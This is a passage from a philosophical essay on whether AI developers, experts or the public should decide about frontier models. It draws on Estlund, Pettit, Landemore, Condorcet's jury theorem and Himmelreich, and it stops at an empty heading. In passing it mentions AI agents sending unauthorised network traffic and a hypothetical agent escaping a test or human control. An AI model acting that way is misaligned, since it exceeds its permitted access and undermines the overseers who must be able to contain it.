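Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best gave people the right to rule, Catholics would have that right as long as Catholicism were true. Almost nobody believes this. Estlund thinks the argument is no better when it is made for economists, and the same objection applies to AI systems.

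In his later work, as Brennan summarises it, Estlund divides the case for epistocracy into three claims:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know more of those answers than others do.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. The argument about AI also needs the third claim, but its premises do not include it.

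Brennan replies that he never relied on the inference from expertise to authority. He holds only that incompetent people should *not* have power over others, which rules some people out without giving anyone authority. This avoids the fallacy, but it is much less useful to AI companies than it first appears. The principle might justify excluding an ignorant public from decisions about frontier models, but it would not justify putting Anthropic's chief executive in charge of them.

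Companies can also reply that a developer withholding its own model is not giving anyone orders, so it may not need the kind of authority Estlund has in mind. Similarly, a nutritionist may refuse to sell people pills but may not force them to follow a diet. Estlund's objection is stronger when experts use the state to stop other people from building or using a model. A developer also needs more than confidence in its own judgment of the danger to justify a release that puts bystanders at risk.

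### Choosing the experts

Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if the claim to expertise is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. *Why Not Epistocracy?* applies this test to Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education tends to help people govern wisely, but educated people may also differ from everyone else in ways that could cancel out the benefit. If they were more racist than average, for instance, giving them more votes might produce worse laws.

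A reformer could correct for this by choosing a group of educated voters that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund answers that a reasonable person could still suspect some bias that is hard to measure, or one nobody has thought of. This reasonable suspicion is enough for his argument even if no such bias exists, because on his view nobody should have to obey rulers whose superiority they can reasonably doubt.

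Specialists at AI developers are likely to be biased by their financial interests, since they work for companies that profit from releasing models and many may own shares. They are also self-selected, because someone who believes that nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to apply for a job building them. The same problem affects researchers who study catastrophic risk, a career unlikely to attract people who consider that risk a fantasy. Both groups may be full of able people and still give a lopsided picture of what informed people would think.

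The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that no plausible arrangement, including democracy, could meet Estlund's standard, because people can reasonably suspect an ordinary majority of bias too. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also finds that his argument leaves some forms of epistocracy untouched. Estlund concedes part of this, saying that his essay rebuts Mill's proposal but does not defend equal votes, and that he is not sure he would want to defend them. Brennan accepts that restricting the vote would fail a test of this kind, but he considers it less unjust than letting incompetent voters govern.

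*Authority and Expertise* makes a more practical objection. Obeying an expert is useful when it is easier than working out the answer oneself. Across politics as a whole, citizens either have no reason to habitually obey experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has general authority over everyone. This seems right, but it leaves room for authority over narrow questions. Most people could reasonably defer to a good laboratory on whether a model can help design a pathogen, but its staff would need a different justification for deciding what to do about it.

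The right people are also easier to find when the job is narrow. *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there is no way to identify the politically competent, which is a serious problem for a voting test. Testing whether someone understands machine learning is much easier. But people who disagree about what a society should risk would also disagree about how to test someone's judgment on that question.

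### Diverse groups and similar experts

Another objection to expert control is that experts might not make the better decision. Aristotle noticed that the wisest person in a city would usually do better by consulting a few others. Estlund explains that the top several candidates in an exam would score higher working together than the best candidate would alone, even though including the others lowers the group's average ability.

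Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, makes a general defence of democracy that draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They argue that a group's cognitive diversity matters more in solving problems than its members' ability, because people who think alike get stuck in the same place, however able they are. Cognitive diversity means differences in how people picture a problem, sort it into categories, search for solutions and predict results.

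She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts the defendant's guilt and the discussion that follows brings out facts that each juror had missed alone. She argues that when people vote without discussion, diversity matters as much as ability, because people who look at different aspects of a question tend to make different mistakes. One voter might judge a presidential candidate on social policy and another on economics, so when one is wrong, the other is more likely to be right.

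The film is fiction, and the mathematics has attracted strong criticism. John Weymark's *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the assumptions of the Hong–Page theorem cannot hold when a group has only two options. That would rule out applying the theorem to a yes-or-no vote on releasing a model, though not to a discussion of staged access, extra safeguards and delay. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) accuses Hong, Page and Landemore of misstating what the theorem proves. Citizens also disagree about what they want, and people trying to solve different problems may gain less from each other's methods.

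The case for diversity is also not necessarily a case for democracy. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) accepts that the rule of many beats the rule of few, but asks whether the rule of all beats the rule of "the many but not quite all". Landemore's argument does not seem to guarantee that it does. Estlund points out that the wise could listen to everybody's ideas and then vote among themselves. Microsoft's consultation on its code of conduct for models worked in much the same way.

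A more modest claim holds despite these objections. A nurse, a bank's security officer and a machine-learning engineer would probably notice different dangers in the same model, some of which a panel of three engineers would miss. This is a good argument for mixed panels, and perhaps for the citizens' assembly on AI that Landemore has since proposed with Audrey Tang, but a weak one for a referendum.

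### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a mathematical argument for large groups that does not depend on Hong and Page's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty.

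If 101 members vote independently and each is right with probability 0.55, the probability of exactly *k* correct votes is C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 101. A correct majority needs at least 51 correct votes, and adding up the probabilities from 51 to 101 gives about 84%. People who are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss can therefore form quite a reliable group. But if each member is right with probability 0.45, the same sum gives only about 16%, because majority voting amplifies a tendency to be wrong as well as a tendency to be right.

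The result also depends heavily on voters judging independently. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard model in which each voter sometimes copies a shared source, such as an influential commentator, and otherwise uses their own judgement. The last column of the table assumes that members copy the source one time in five and that the source, like each member, is right 55% of the time.

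| Size of group | Independent members, each right 55% of the time | Independent members, each right 45% of the time | Members right 55% of the time who share a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 61% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55% |

With a shared source, the group of 1,001 does worse than the group of 11. The larger group is right almost exactly when the source is right, so it is about as accurate as the source alone. Karge shows that in this simple case the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying rate. Here that is only 0.04, which anyone looking at the votes might easily miss.

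When the source is wrong, a member votes correctly only by ignoring it and then judging well, which has a probability of 0.55 × (1 − copying rate). This probability falls below one half, and the guarantee fails, once members copy the source more than one time in eleven (about 9%). A large group is then almost certain to be wrong whenever its source is. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2026) trace this limit to work from 1989, which found that a single influential source can cap a group's accuracy however large the group becomes.

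Voters can err together without copying each other if something influences them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods among these common causes. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, suggest that members of juries and many expert panels normally share the same evidence. If that evidence misleads everyone, the members of a larger panel will agree more but be no more accurate.

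In AI policy, experts and the public probably both rely on shared sources. Specialists read many of the same benchmark results and company reports, and the companies hold most of the data that could correct any errors. The public hears about AI from a limited number of journalists and executives. In simulations, Braha and de Aguiar found that majorities were less accurate in networks where a few hubs had most of the connections. AI seems to have a similar structure, with three leading laboratories. An evaluator with separate access to a model may therefore contribute more than another hundred people reading the developer's summary.

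It is harder to say whether the members of either group are right more than half the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that without particular evidence of voters' competence, the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold. They become likely to hold if better reasoners receive more weight, which favors epistocracy, but someone would first have to identify those reasoners. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a model can write working malware is such a question, but how much malware is worth tolerating may not be.

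### How far AI experts disagree

In November 2026 AI experts were far apart on some of the largest questions, so the public could not defer to them without picking a side. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the update's authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

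The same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They too call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they believe its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities, and they do not assume that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience to AI's harms the most neglected defence.

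The two groups seem to disagree more about what happens next than about today's systems. More data may eventually settle part of the disagreement, but the AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Anyone who relies on that estimate would share its errors, as in the last column of the table.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* that where real expertise exists and people can trust an authority to act on it, a democratic decision adds little to the quality of the answer. The higher the stakes, the less weight she gives to other reasons for voting. Where even the experts disagree and nobody can be relied on for the right answer, she finds a strong case for democracy. By her test, specialists have a good claim to judge whether a model can hack into a bank, but a much weaker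 claim to decide how fast the world should develop AI.

A separate worry is that the experts may be unrepresentative, even if they all agree. *Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes this criticism of research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In a passage quoted in freedomandutility's *Technocracy vs populism* (2021), they object to tying the subject to a niche belief system championed by "an unrepresentative, powerful minority of the world". They add that being unrepresentative does not make the beliefs false, but they think relying on one narrow outlook is risky when so much is uncertain. This is close to Estlund's worry about hidden bias.

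In a post, the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility suggests, as rules of thumb, following public opinion more when uncertainty is high and experts more when the options differ greatly in how good or bad they would be. Existential risk has both features, so the rules conflict. A commenter mentioned a study of the First French Empire in which fairly technocratic policies got better results, but considered it very weak evidence for favouring experts in general.

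Expert disagreement about AI does not show that laypeople would judge it better. When two doctors disagree about an operation, the patient has less reason to obey either of them but gains no medical skill. The patient still decides, regardless of skill, because it is the patient's body. Experts also still agree on a good deal. A voter who assumed that AI had stopped improving, for example, would be contradicting both the AI Futures Project and its critics.

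Disagreement among experts is most damaging to the idea that a government can stay neutral by leaving the matter to them. A minister who put the AI Futures Project in charge would presumably get a policy built around the possible arrival of superhuman AI within a couple of years, while one who appointed Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would presumably get a policy built around stronger institutions. Both groups are well informed, but choosing either would already settle much of the policy.

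## Why a benevolent decision-maker may still lack the right to decide

Estlund's remark that being right does not make anyone boss suggests that the people who control frontier models may lack the right to decide for others, even if they are as competent as they claim and sincerely want to help everyone. But the remark does not explain what the people under their control have to complain about. Philosophers have proposed three complaints: that such decision-makers are masters, that they make other people their inferiors, and that nobody authorised them.

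### Kind masters

In ancient Rome, a slave with an indulgent owner might do much as he liked, but only for as long as the owner allowed it. Republicans, the philosophers who trace their idea of freedom to Rome, hold that this slave was unfree even if his owner never gave him an order. One of them, Philip Pettit, explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that people suffer domination when someone else has the power to interfere at will in their choices. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it or misrepresenting it. Pettit imagines workers who can say what they like about politics, but only because their employer, who could fire them for it, allows it.

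Applied to frontier models, the argument runs:

1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere at will in their important choices, even if that never happens.
2. Whoever controls a frontier model can interfere in the important choices of people who depend on it, for example by changing or withdrawing it.
3. Nothing outside the controllers' own will reliably stops them.
4. So they dominate those people, however well they treat them.

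The argument applies only to important choices. Pettit objects to domination when it threatens basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, communicating and making contracts. These choices change with technology. The owner of a business that runs on a model might have a serious complaint if she lost access to it, while someone who only used a chatbot to write birthday poems would not. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A founder is not free in this sense if she has reason to keep quiet about her supplier's safety record in case it cuts off her access, even if the supplier would never do so.

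Political choices are a special case. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) argues that social media companies have "quasi-public" power because they can interfere with what people do as citizens, such as speaking and organising. A developer would have similar power over voters who relied on its model to learn about candidates.

In the third premise, "at will" means without an effective check, so even a wise and kind decision can be made at will. Anthropic may have had good reasons to drop its commitment to limit its models' risks regardless of what its rivals did, but the people the commitment protected had no way to make Anthropic keep it.

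Pettit's work on the state suggests what would make a developer's power less arbitrary. A state can dominate people by keeping them inside its borders, by treating similar people differently, or by imposing whatever general laws it likes. His remedies are a right to leave, the rule of law with independent courts, and elections backed by protest and legal challenge. The equivalents for a developer might be:

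- users can take their data and go elsewhere;
- the rules on access are public and apply to everyone, and an independent body hears appeals and can overrule the company;
- people who live with the rules have some means of forcing a change in them.

Checks on a company must not depend on its goodwill. Aytac argues that Facebook's Oversight Board still relies on the goodwill of the company's executives, even though it can reverse the company's decisions about content. The same may be true of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because Anthropic created it.

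Some appeals will fail, and Pettit asks only that the people who lose, such as residents who must accept a new prison in their neighbourhood, have reason to see the result as tough luck rather than ill will. A security firm that Anthropic left off its list of Mythos partners could see its exclusion that way if it had failed to meet public criteria that were applied independently. If company staff chose the partners they thought best, the firm would have to trust them. Having government officials choose instead would not help much if their criteria were secret.

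The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that any public strong enough to check a state would dominate each citizen. Pettit replies that a public which can act only through fixed procedures, such as elections and court cases, has no means of singling out individuals. Drivers who follow the rules of the road jointly prevent collisions, but those rules give them no way to coordinate an attack on cyclists. If Pettit is right, a public body that could overturn an AI model's release under published rules would be less threatening than one that could decide which individuals may use the model.

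### Users who can leave and people who cannot

One objection is that people are hardly under a master's power if they can leave. Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that competition protects people from arbitrary power much as the rule of law does. A mining company that is the only employer in town can mistreat its workers because they have nowhere else to go. If many employers compete and workers can easily move between them, an employer that mistreats its workers loses them. Pettit himself accepts that nobody would be at a master's mercy in a labour market that worked this well.

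Taylor compares accepting a manager's orders to letting a sushi chef choose the meal. The customer gives up control, but only within understood limits (the chef may not serve a burrito), and can go to another restaurant. Choosing a chatbot can be similar. In Lee's test, Claude withheld weight-loss advice that GPT and Grok gave, so a dissatisfied Claude user could have switched to a competitor.

This is a good reply for ordinary users, and it works better for chatbots than for social media. Aytac points out that leaving a dominant social network means losing the audience that makes it useful, whereas most people can use a chatbot that none of their friends use. But Taylor's ideal market has many sellers, and only a few companies make the most capable models. A firm that cannot get Mythos may find no equivalent for sale to the public. More competition would help such a firm, but it might also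 push developers to release models faster, and other people would share the resulting risk.

The right to leave does not help many of those people, because they have no account to cancel. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, counts indirect users and the wider society among those under developers' power. A hospital patient may depend on a model that the hospital chose. A translator may lose clients to a model she has never used, and boycotting it will not bring them back. Criminals may use a model to rob the customers of a bank that uses no AI.

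The republican argument is also weaker here. The developer can change how its model treats the patient, so it has something like a master's power over him. It has no such power over the bank's customers, because the criminals are the ones who interfere with them. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's earlier definition of interference as a "more or less intentional attempt" to worsen someone's choices, which a careless release is not. But Pettit's recent paper counts the power to treat people's interests with negligent indifference among the imbalances that law should correct, so the theory might extend to recklessness.

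Pettit's account of domination is harder to apply to accidents. He holds that agents who do not know they have the means to interfere lack the power to do so. When OpenAI's engineers failed to see what their AI agents' unauthorised traffic meant, the company may have been negligent, but it was not dominating anyone. Nor does a company dominate people merely because it might one day build an AI that would let it. Pettit would call that a possibility of domination, to be taken more seriously the more likely it is.

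### Equal standing

Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about inferiority. As Pettit summarises his view, everyone has a claim not to be placed below another person in a social hierarchy. A company's chief executive can be someone's superior in this sense, though the company itself cannot.

Kolodny argues that unequal power is tolerable when something tempers it. The power may be brief, narrow or easy to escape, like a pilot's authority over passengers. A state's power is none of these, so its officials must act for impersonal reasons, live under their own rules and answer to citizens, who should have equal opportunities to influence them. The heads of AI companies meet some of these conditions. For example, they would be in danger themselves if a model escaped human control. But most people have little opportunity to influence them, and nobody can opt out of a global risk.

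Even so, Kolodny's account may excuse a benevolent executive too easily. According to Pettit, a critic who may not be presenting the view at its best, it holds that this kind of inferiority exists only between people who have a real relationship and are aware of the difference in power. A farmer who has never heard of Anthropic would then not be its chief executive's inferior, even though a decision made at the company might endanger him. Pettit adds that, on this view, superiors can remove the inferiority by declining to exercise or endorse their power. A modest executive might do this without giving up any power.

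The political theorist Iris Marion Young had a broader view that covers the farmer. She thought a just society lets people develop and express themselves and take part in deciding what they do and under what conditions. She also used the word "domination", but she thought people could be dominated without having a master or being aware of one. It is enough that others can "determine without reciprocation the conditions of their action", including through the indirect effects of what those others do.

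Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, apply Young's view to AI. Their premises are that people should share control over whatever shapes their actions, and that AI systems shape people's actions when they rank search results, screen job applicants or flag benefit claims as fraudulent. They conclude that the people affected should have representatives, especially if they belong to oppressed groups, and that decision-makers must give those representatives' views due weight. This conclusion would hold even if representation did not improve the systems.

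They also offer evidence that people care how decisions are made. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are more satisfied with a result, even an unfavourable one, if they think the process was fair. Two things that matter are voice (the chance to be heard) and benevolence (the decision-maker's evident willingness to consider people's needs).

In a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The algorithm seemed fairer to members when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from its recommendation, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not have this effect. Wielinga and Buijsman think the members valued being able to discuss the division and seeing that no better one was available. They concede that members may instead have approved of the algorithm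 simply because experimenting showed them it had already found the best division.

If people wanted a say, a developer should give them one, but if they only wanted proof that the result was good, a convincing demonstration might be enough. The study cannot show which they wanted, because it gave them both the power to change the result and the chance to examine alternatives. An experiment could separate the two motives by letting one group see the alternatives without being able to choose them, and letting another overrule the algorithm without seeing them.

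A second study has a similar weakness. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found in 2022 that people considered an algorithm's decision illegitimate if it rested on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the result was favourable. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may dislike such grounds only because they expect them to produce more mistakes. Both experiments also measured perceived fairness, which a company could raise by holding a consultation it planned to ignore. Young's argument better supports Wielinga and Buijsman's conclusion because it doesn't depend on how people feel about a procedure.

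One objection is that people can be equals without having a say in everything that affects them. In a democracy they can already vote for a legislature that regulates AI. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that such laws leave many important choices open. A parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text has not decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. That is true, but parliaments also made no decision about most earlier machines that replaced workers. Unless a decision must shape people's lives to some minimum degree before they are owed a say in it, the argument would put a large part of the economy to a vote. Wielinga and Buijsman do not specify how much influence is too much.

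### Public authorisation

The remaining complaint is about whether the decision-maker has the right to decide. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what power is for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last question with bail. An ordinary citizen might set the same conditions as a magistrate, after an equally fair hearing, and still have no right to set them.

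The political scientists Erman and Furendal apply this question to AI developers in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They distinguish "democratic agents", which people have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", which promote values such as openness and accountability. Voters authorise the European Parliament directly. Governments can also delegate authority, as they did when they gave the Red Cross the job of monitoring humanitarian law under the Geneva Conventions. Technology companies have expertise and market power, but "no one has in fact authorized them" to decide for others. By this standard, Microsoft's consultation on its code of conduct might make it an agent of democracy, but could not give it the authorisation that a democratic agent needs.

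Authorisation is not enough, because the public also needs to see the reasons for a decision. Stanger accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger substantial help with making a pathogen, but she asks which trade-offs a free people would choose "in daylight". *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice* (2020), by the philosopher Annette Zimmermann and two co-authors, makes a related demand. Wielinga and Buijsman summarise it as a call for collective deliberation about AI.

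The argument is that decisions about frontier models seriously affect the public, that this kind of power needs public authorisation and public reasons, and that developers lack the authorisation and only partly supply the reasons.

An executive could fairly object that firms make important decisions every day without a vote. A supermarket chain can close the only shop in a village, and a car manufacturer can shut a factory that a whole town depends on. Most people accept that owners may make such choices within the law.

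In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that ownership is a weaker defence of control over AI than over a village shop, because AI systems often draw on open-source software, publicly funded research and, in some cases, unjustly acquired data. This counts against an absolute right to do as one likes with a model. But many medicines and phones also depend on public research, so this dependence does not set AI apart.

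Lazar offers a better test. He thinks standards of legitimacy apply most strictly to the state, but also apply to some extent to anyone who uses power to govern others when the stakes are comparably high. In *Lecture I* (2024) he includes ChatGPT and Claude among the systems that now stand between people and shape how they communicate. Writing the rules for such a system looks like governing, whereas setting its subscription price usually does not. It is less clear whether the test covers the decision to train a dangerous model, because a developer who trains one might kill people but does not give anyone orders.

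That decision is easier to compare with decisions in other hazardous industries. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new medicine, and an energy company needs a licence to run a reactor. Voters do not approve each medicine, but their representatives created the regulator and can change its rules. The argument therefore requires only that frontier AI be about as dangerous as these industries, in which case American developers need unusually little permission. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and if it is no more dangerous than ordinary software, this part of the argument fails.

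American developers might answer that an elected president has in effect authorised them, because his June order made the federal scheme voluntary. This argument has some merit, since he knew about the risks and left many decisions to the companies. But the order mostly left companies as free as they already were, whereas the Geneva Conventions gave a named body a particular task. The president also cannot authorise developers on behalf of people in other countries.

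Deciding who should speak for the people AI affects is difficult. Erman and Furendal say in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI's development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons doubts that states will ever give non-citizens a vote, and notes that it is hard to work out whom any particular system affects, and how much.

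### Contestation, voice and authorisation

Pettit's argument requires contestation, meaning that people can challenge a decision in front of someone with the power to change it. Wielinga and Buijsman's requires a voice that decision-makers take seriously. Erman and Furendal's requires authorisation by the public or by a body that the public has authorised. An arrangement can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

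| Arrangement | Contestation | Voice | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer must obey an independent appeals panel set up by contract | Yes | Only for those who appeal | No |
| Microsoft consults the public on its code of conduct | No | Limited, since the company decides what to do with the comments | No |
| The NSA director decides which models the federal scheme covers | Very limited, since the benchmark is classified | No | Yes, through an elected president |
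| A country approves a model's release by referendum, with no appeal | No | Yes for voters, no for people abroad | Yes, but only for that country |

The NSA director can give a better answer than Anthropic's chief executive when asked who gave them the right to decide. But Anthropic publishes its safety policy, so outsiders can examine its standards more easily than a classified benchmark. Someone who cares mainly about authorisation might prefer the director, while someone who wants to be able to challenge decisions might trust neither.

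The demands also apply at different times. If an AI agent escapes from a test, the engineers who shut it down cannot consult everyone it might harm. A legislature can authorise them in advance, and a court can hear complaints afterwards. People would need a voice in the decision itself earlier, when they could still help decide what the engineers may do in an emergency and whether the company should run such tests at all.

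## Objections to giving the public a direct say

People can influence decisions about AI without making those decisions themselves, because they can elect representatives who pass laws and oversee regulators. Some reformers want the public to take part more directly. The best-known case against them comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He rejects the view that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections to broad and direct participation:

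1. It rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create a demand for legitimacy that participation would answer.
2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing ways of governing.
3. It takes so many resources that it leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so it creates popular oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice, to the injustices that prompt the call for it.

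Himmelreich would make government administration more democratic instead of widening participation. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI are misconceptions, although they grant that doing so may have drawbacks.

### Legitimacy and existing institutions

Himmelreich thinks participation needs a justification because it is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, explain that he would consider it justified where something coerces people, has pervasive effects on their lives or draws them into a system of cooperation. States do all three, but Himmelreich argues that AI by itself does none of them. For example, if a court jails a defendant on an algorithm's advice, the coercion comes from the court,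 which would need to be legitimate even without the algorithm.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They acknowledge that calling this coercion uses the word unusually broadly. Electricity would also count as coercive by that standard, but hardly anyone concludes that the public should help design power stations.

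Wielinga and Buijsman's reply about pervasive effects is better. Whoever defines "fair" for an AI system influences how it treats particular groups, so its effects do not come only from the surrounding society. They add that social networks and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms. The same seems true of frontier models. Thousands of schools, employers and hospitals may build on the same model, and its developer made most of the decisions about how it behaves. But this shows only that someone with democratic authority should oversee those decisions. A legislature could do that without asking everyone to take part.

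Himmelreich thinks existing institutions are enough, and that they should make coarse-grained decisions, such as setting performance standards, while developers and other experts make fine-grained ones, such as which data to train a model on. This line is hard to draw in practice. Suppose a council decides that neighbours should share the electricity from their solar panels fairly. Whoever programs the system for charging their cars still has to decide what counts as fair. One design might use the electricity very efficiently but give drivers little choice about when to charge, while another might give them more choice but waste some electricity.

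Wielinga and Buijsman cite research on Dutch municipalities where civil servants, not elected politicians, decided to develop algorithms. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) adds that lawmakers often lack the expertise to keep up with AI, and that American policy tends to serve industry and the richest citizens.

These are better reasons to repair legislatures and agencies than to bypass them, because a company that can afford to lobby a parliament can also afford to campaign in a referendum. Representative institutions and direct public input can also work together. Lin describes a San Francisco ordinance that banned facial recognition in policing and required officials to give significant weight to public input before adopting surveillance technologies.

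### Cost, oversights and injustice

If 50 million adults each spent one hour on a single decision about releasing a model, it would take about 28,000 working years of 1,800 hours each. A representative panel of 150 people who each spent 40 hours on it would take a little over three.

Himmelreich also objects that the most marginalised people have the least time, money and social connections to take part, which he says "taints the democratic process". Decisions would then reflect the views of people with more free time.

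Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would help. They also warn that a company can exploit the people it consults. Members of a marginalised group who sit on a committee about a new AI tool might mainly help its owners introduce it more smoothly and profitably. To reduce this risk, they would involve people mostly in governing AI, where participants gain some control, and less in designing it, which takes more work. Some people are too ill to take part, so others would have to represent them.

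Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is demanding but think it is worthwhile if representative groups take part instead of everyone. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives more weight to the burden on citizens and proposes indirect democratic oversight. It also suggests that AI could make participation less demanding, for instance by helping people deliberate together or contest a system's decisions directly.

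The objection about moral short-sightedness is harder to assess, because experts have blind spots too. Voters who have read about chatbots and teenagers might spend months on age checks and never consider the low-paid workers who label training data. But Lin thinks a varied group has a good chance of covering more kinds of risk than technology companies' own ethical principles do.

Voters cannot later undo a decision to let a company publish a dangerous model's weights. Defenders of democracy can argue that voters are able to correct their mistakes, but that applies only to reversible decisions, such as a badly chosen age limit.

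Himmelreich's last objection is that more democracy may not correct injustices, because a fair vote can have an unjust result. People often call for more democracy in response to cases such as an algorithm, widely used in American hospitals, that directed fewer medical resources to Black patients. But suppose a facial recognition system makes 90 people in a community of 100 feel safer and often misidentifies the other 10. The 90 may well vote to keep it.

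Lin answers that Himmelreich relies on thin conceptions of democracy, which treat it mainly as competitive elections or the fair adding up of preferences. Small, representative groups that study and discuss a question may do better. Wielinga and Buijsman similarly expect a process that effectively represents oppressed groups to help reduce such injustices. This is plausible, but it means accepting part of Himmelreich's point. The ten people in the example need guaranteed representation and a right to fair treatment, which letting more people vote would not provide.

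Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable, and they consider much of the existing work on participation superficial. They still reject his conclusion. They rank forms of participation on a ladder that Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969. At the bottom, the authorities educate or manipulate citizens into supporting a decision. In the middle, they consult citizens but give their views little weight. At the top, citizens share the power to decide or hold all of it.

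A developer has not moved up this ladder if it can stop inviting people whenever it likes, however carefully it listens. Maas and Moreno Inglés therefore want the law to place an independent person or body in the design process to advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the answers. They also want the people affected by a system to be able to refuse it altogether, an option that participants rarely get. Himmelreich wants stronger institutions too, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether affected people should take part themselves or rely on officials.

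### Who counts as the public

Before a public can decide anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. A vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Countries at least have borders and lists of citizens, but software crosses borders so easily that, as Himmelreich observes, the society affected by AI is global.

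Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should take part in it as an equal. Under the all-subjected principle, only people whom the decision coerces should take part. The two principles would include very different groups of people if, for example, a company in California were deciding whether to release a model that people in India would use.

| Person | Does the release affect them? | Does anyone coerce them? |
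|---|---|---|
| A shopkeeper in Jaipur who chooses to use the model | Yes | No |
| A translator in Chennai who loses clients to it | Yes | No |
| A pensioner in Pune whom criminals defraud with its help | Yes | No |
| A widow in Lucknow who must use it to claim a state benefit | Yes | Yes, but the Indian authorities do, not the developer |
| An engineer in California whose managers tell her to work on the release | Yes | Yes, if she cannot easily leave her job |
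| A voter in Ohio who never uses it | Perhaps | No |

The all-affected principle would give the shopkeeper, the translator and the pensioner the same say as the engineer. If the release affected everyone in India and the United States, Indians would outnumber Americans by about four to one. A shopkeeper who saves ten minutes a day would have as much say as a translator who loses her living. Nobody could list all the voters in advance either, because nobody can know whom criminals will defraud. Lin accepts that including everyone is extremely difficult, and treats the principle as an aspiration that might lead to practical ways for more people to give their opinions.

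The all-subjected principle is easier to apply, but it would leave almost everybody in India out of the decision. It gives the widow, who can already vote in Indian elections, a claim to a say over the benefit system, but gives the pensioner no claim over the release, even though he may have lost his savings. The principle suits governments, which issue orders, better than developers, which can do serious harm without issuing any.

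India's parliament could set the terms on which companies may sell the model there. This would give the shopkeeper and the translator an indirect say, but it would do little for the pensioner if the criminals used the model from another country. To protect him, India would need some influence over the release itself, perhaps through an agreement with the United States.

### Employees and outsiders

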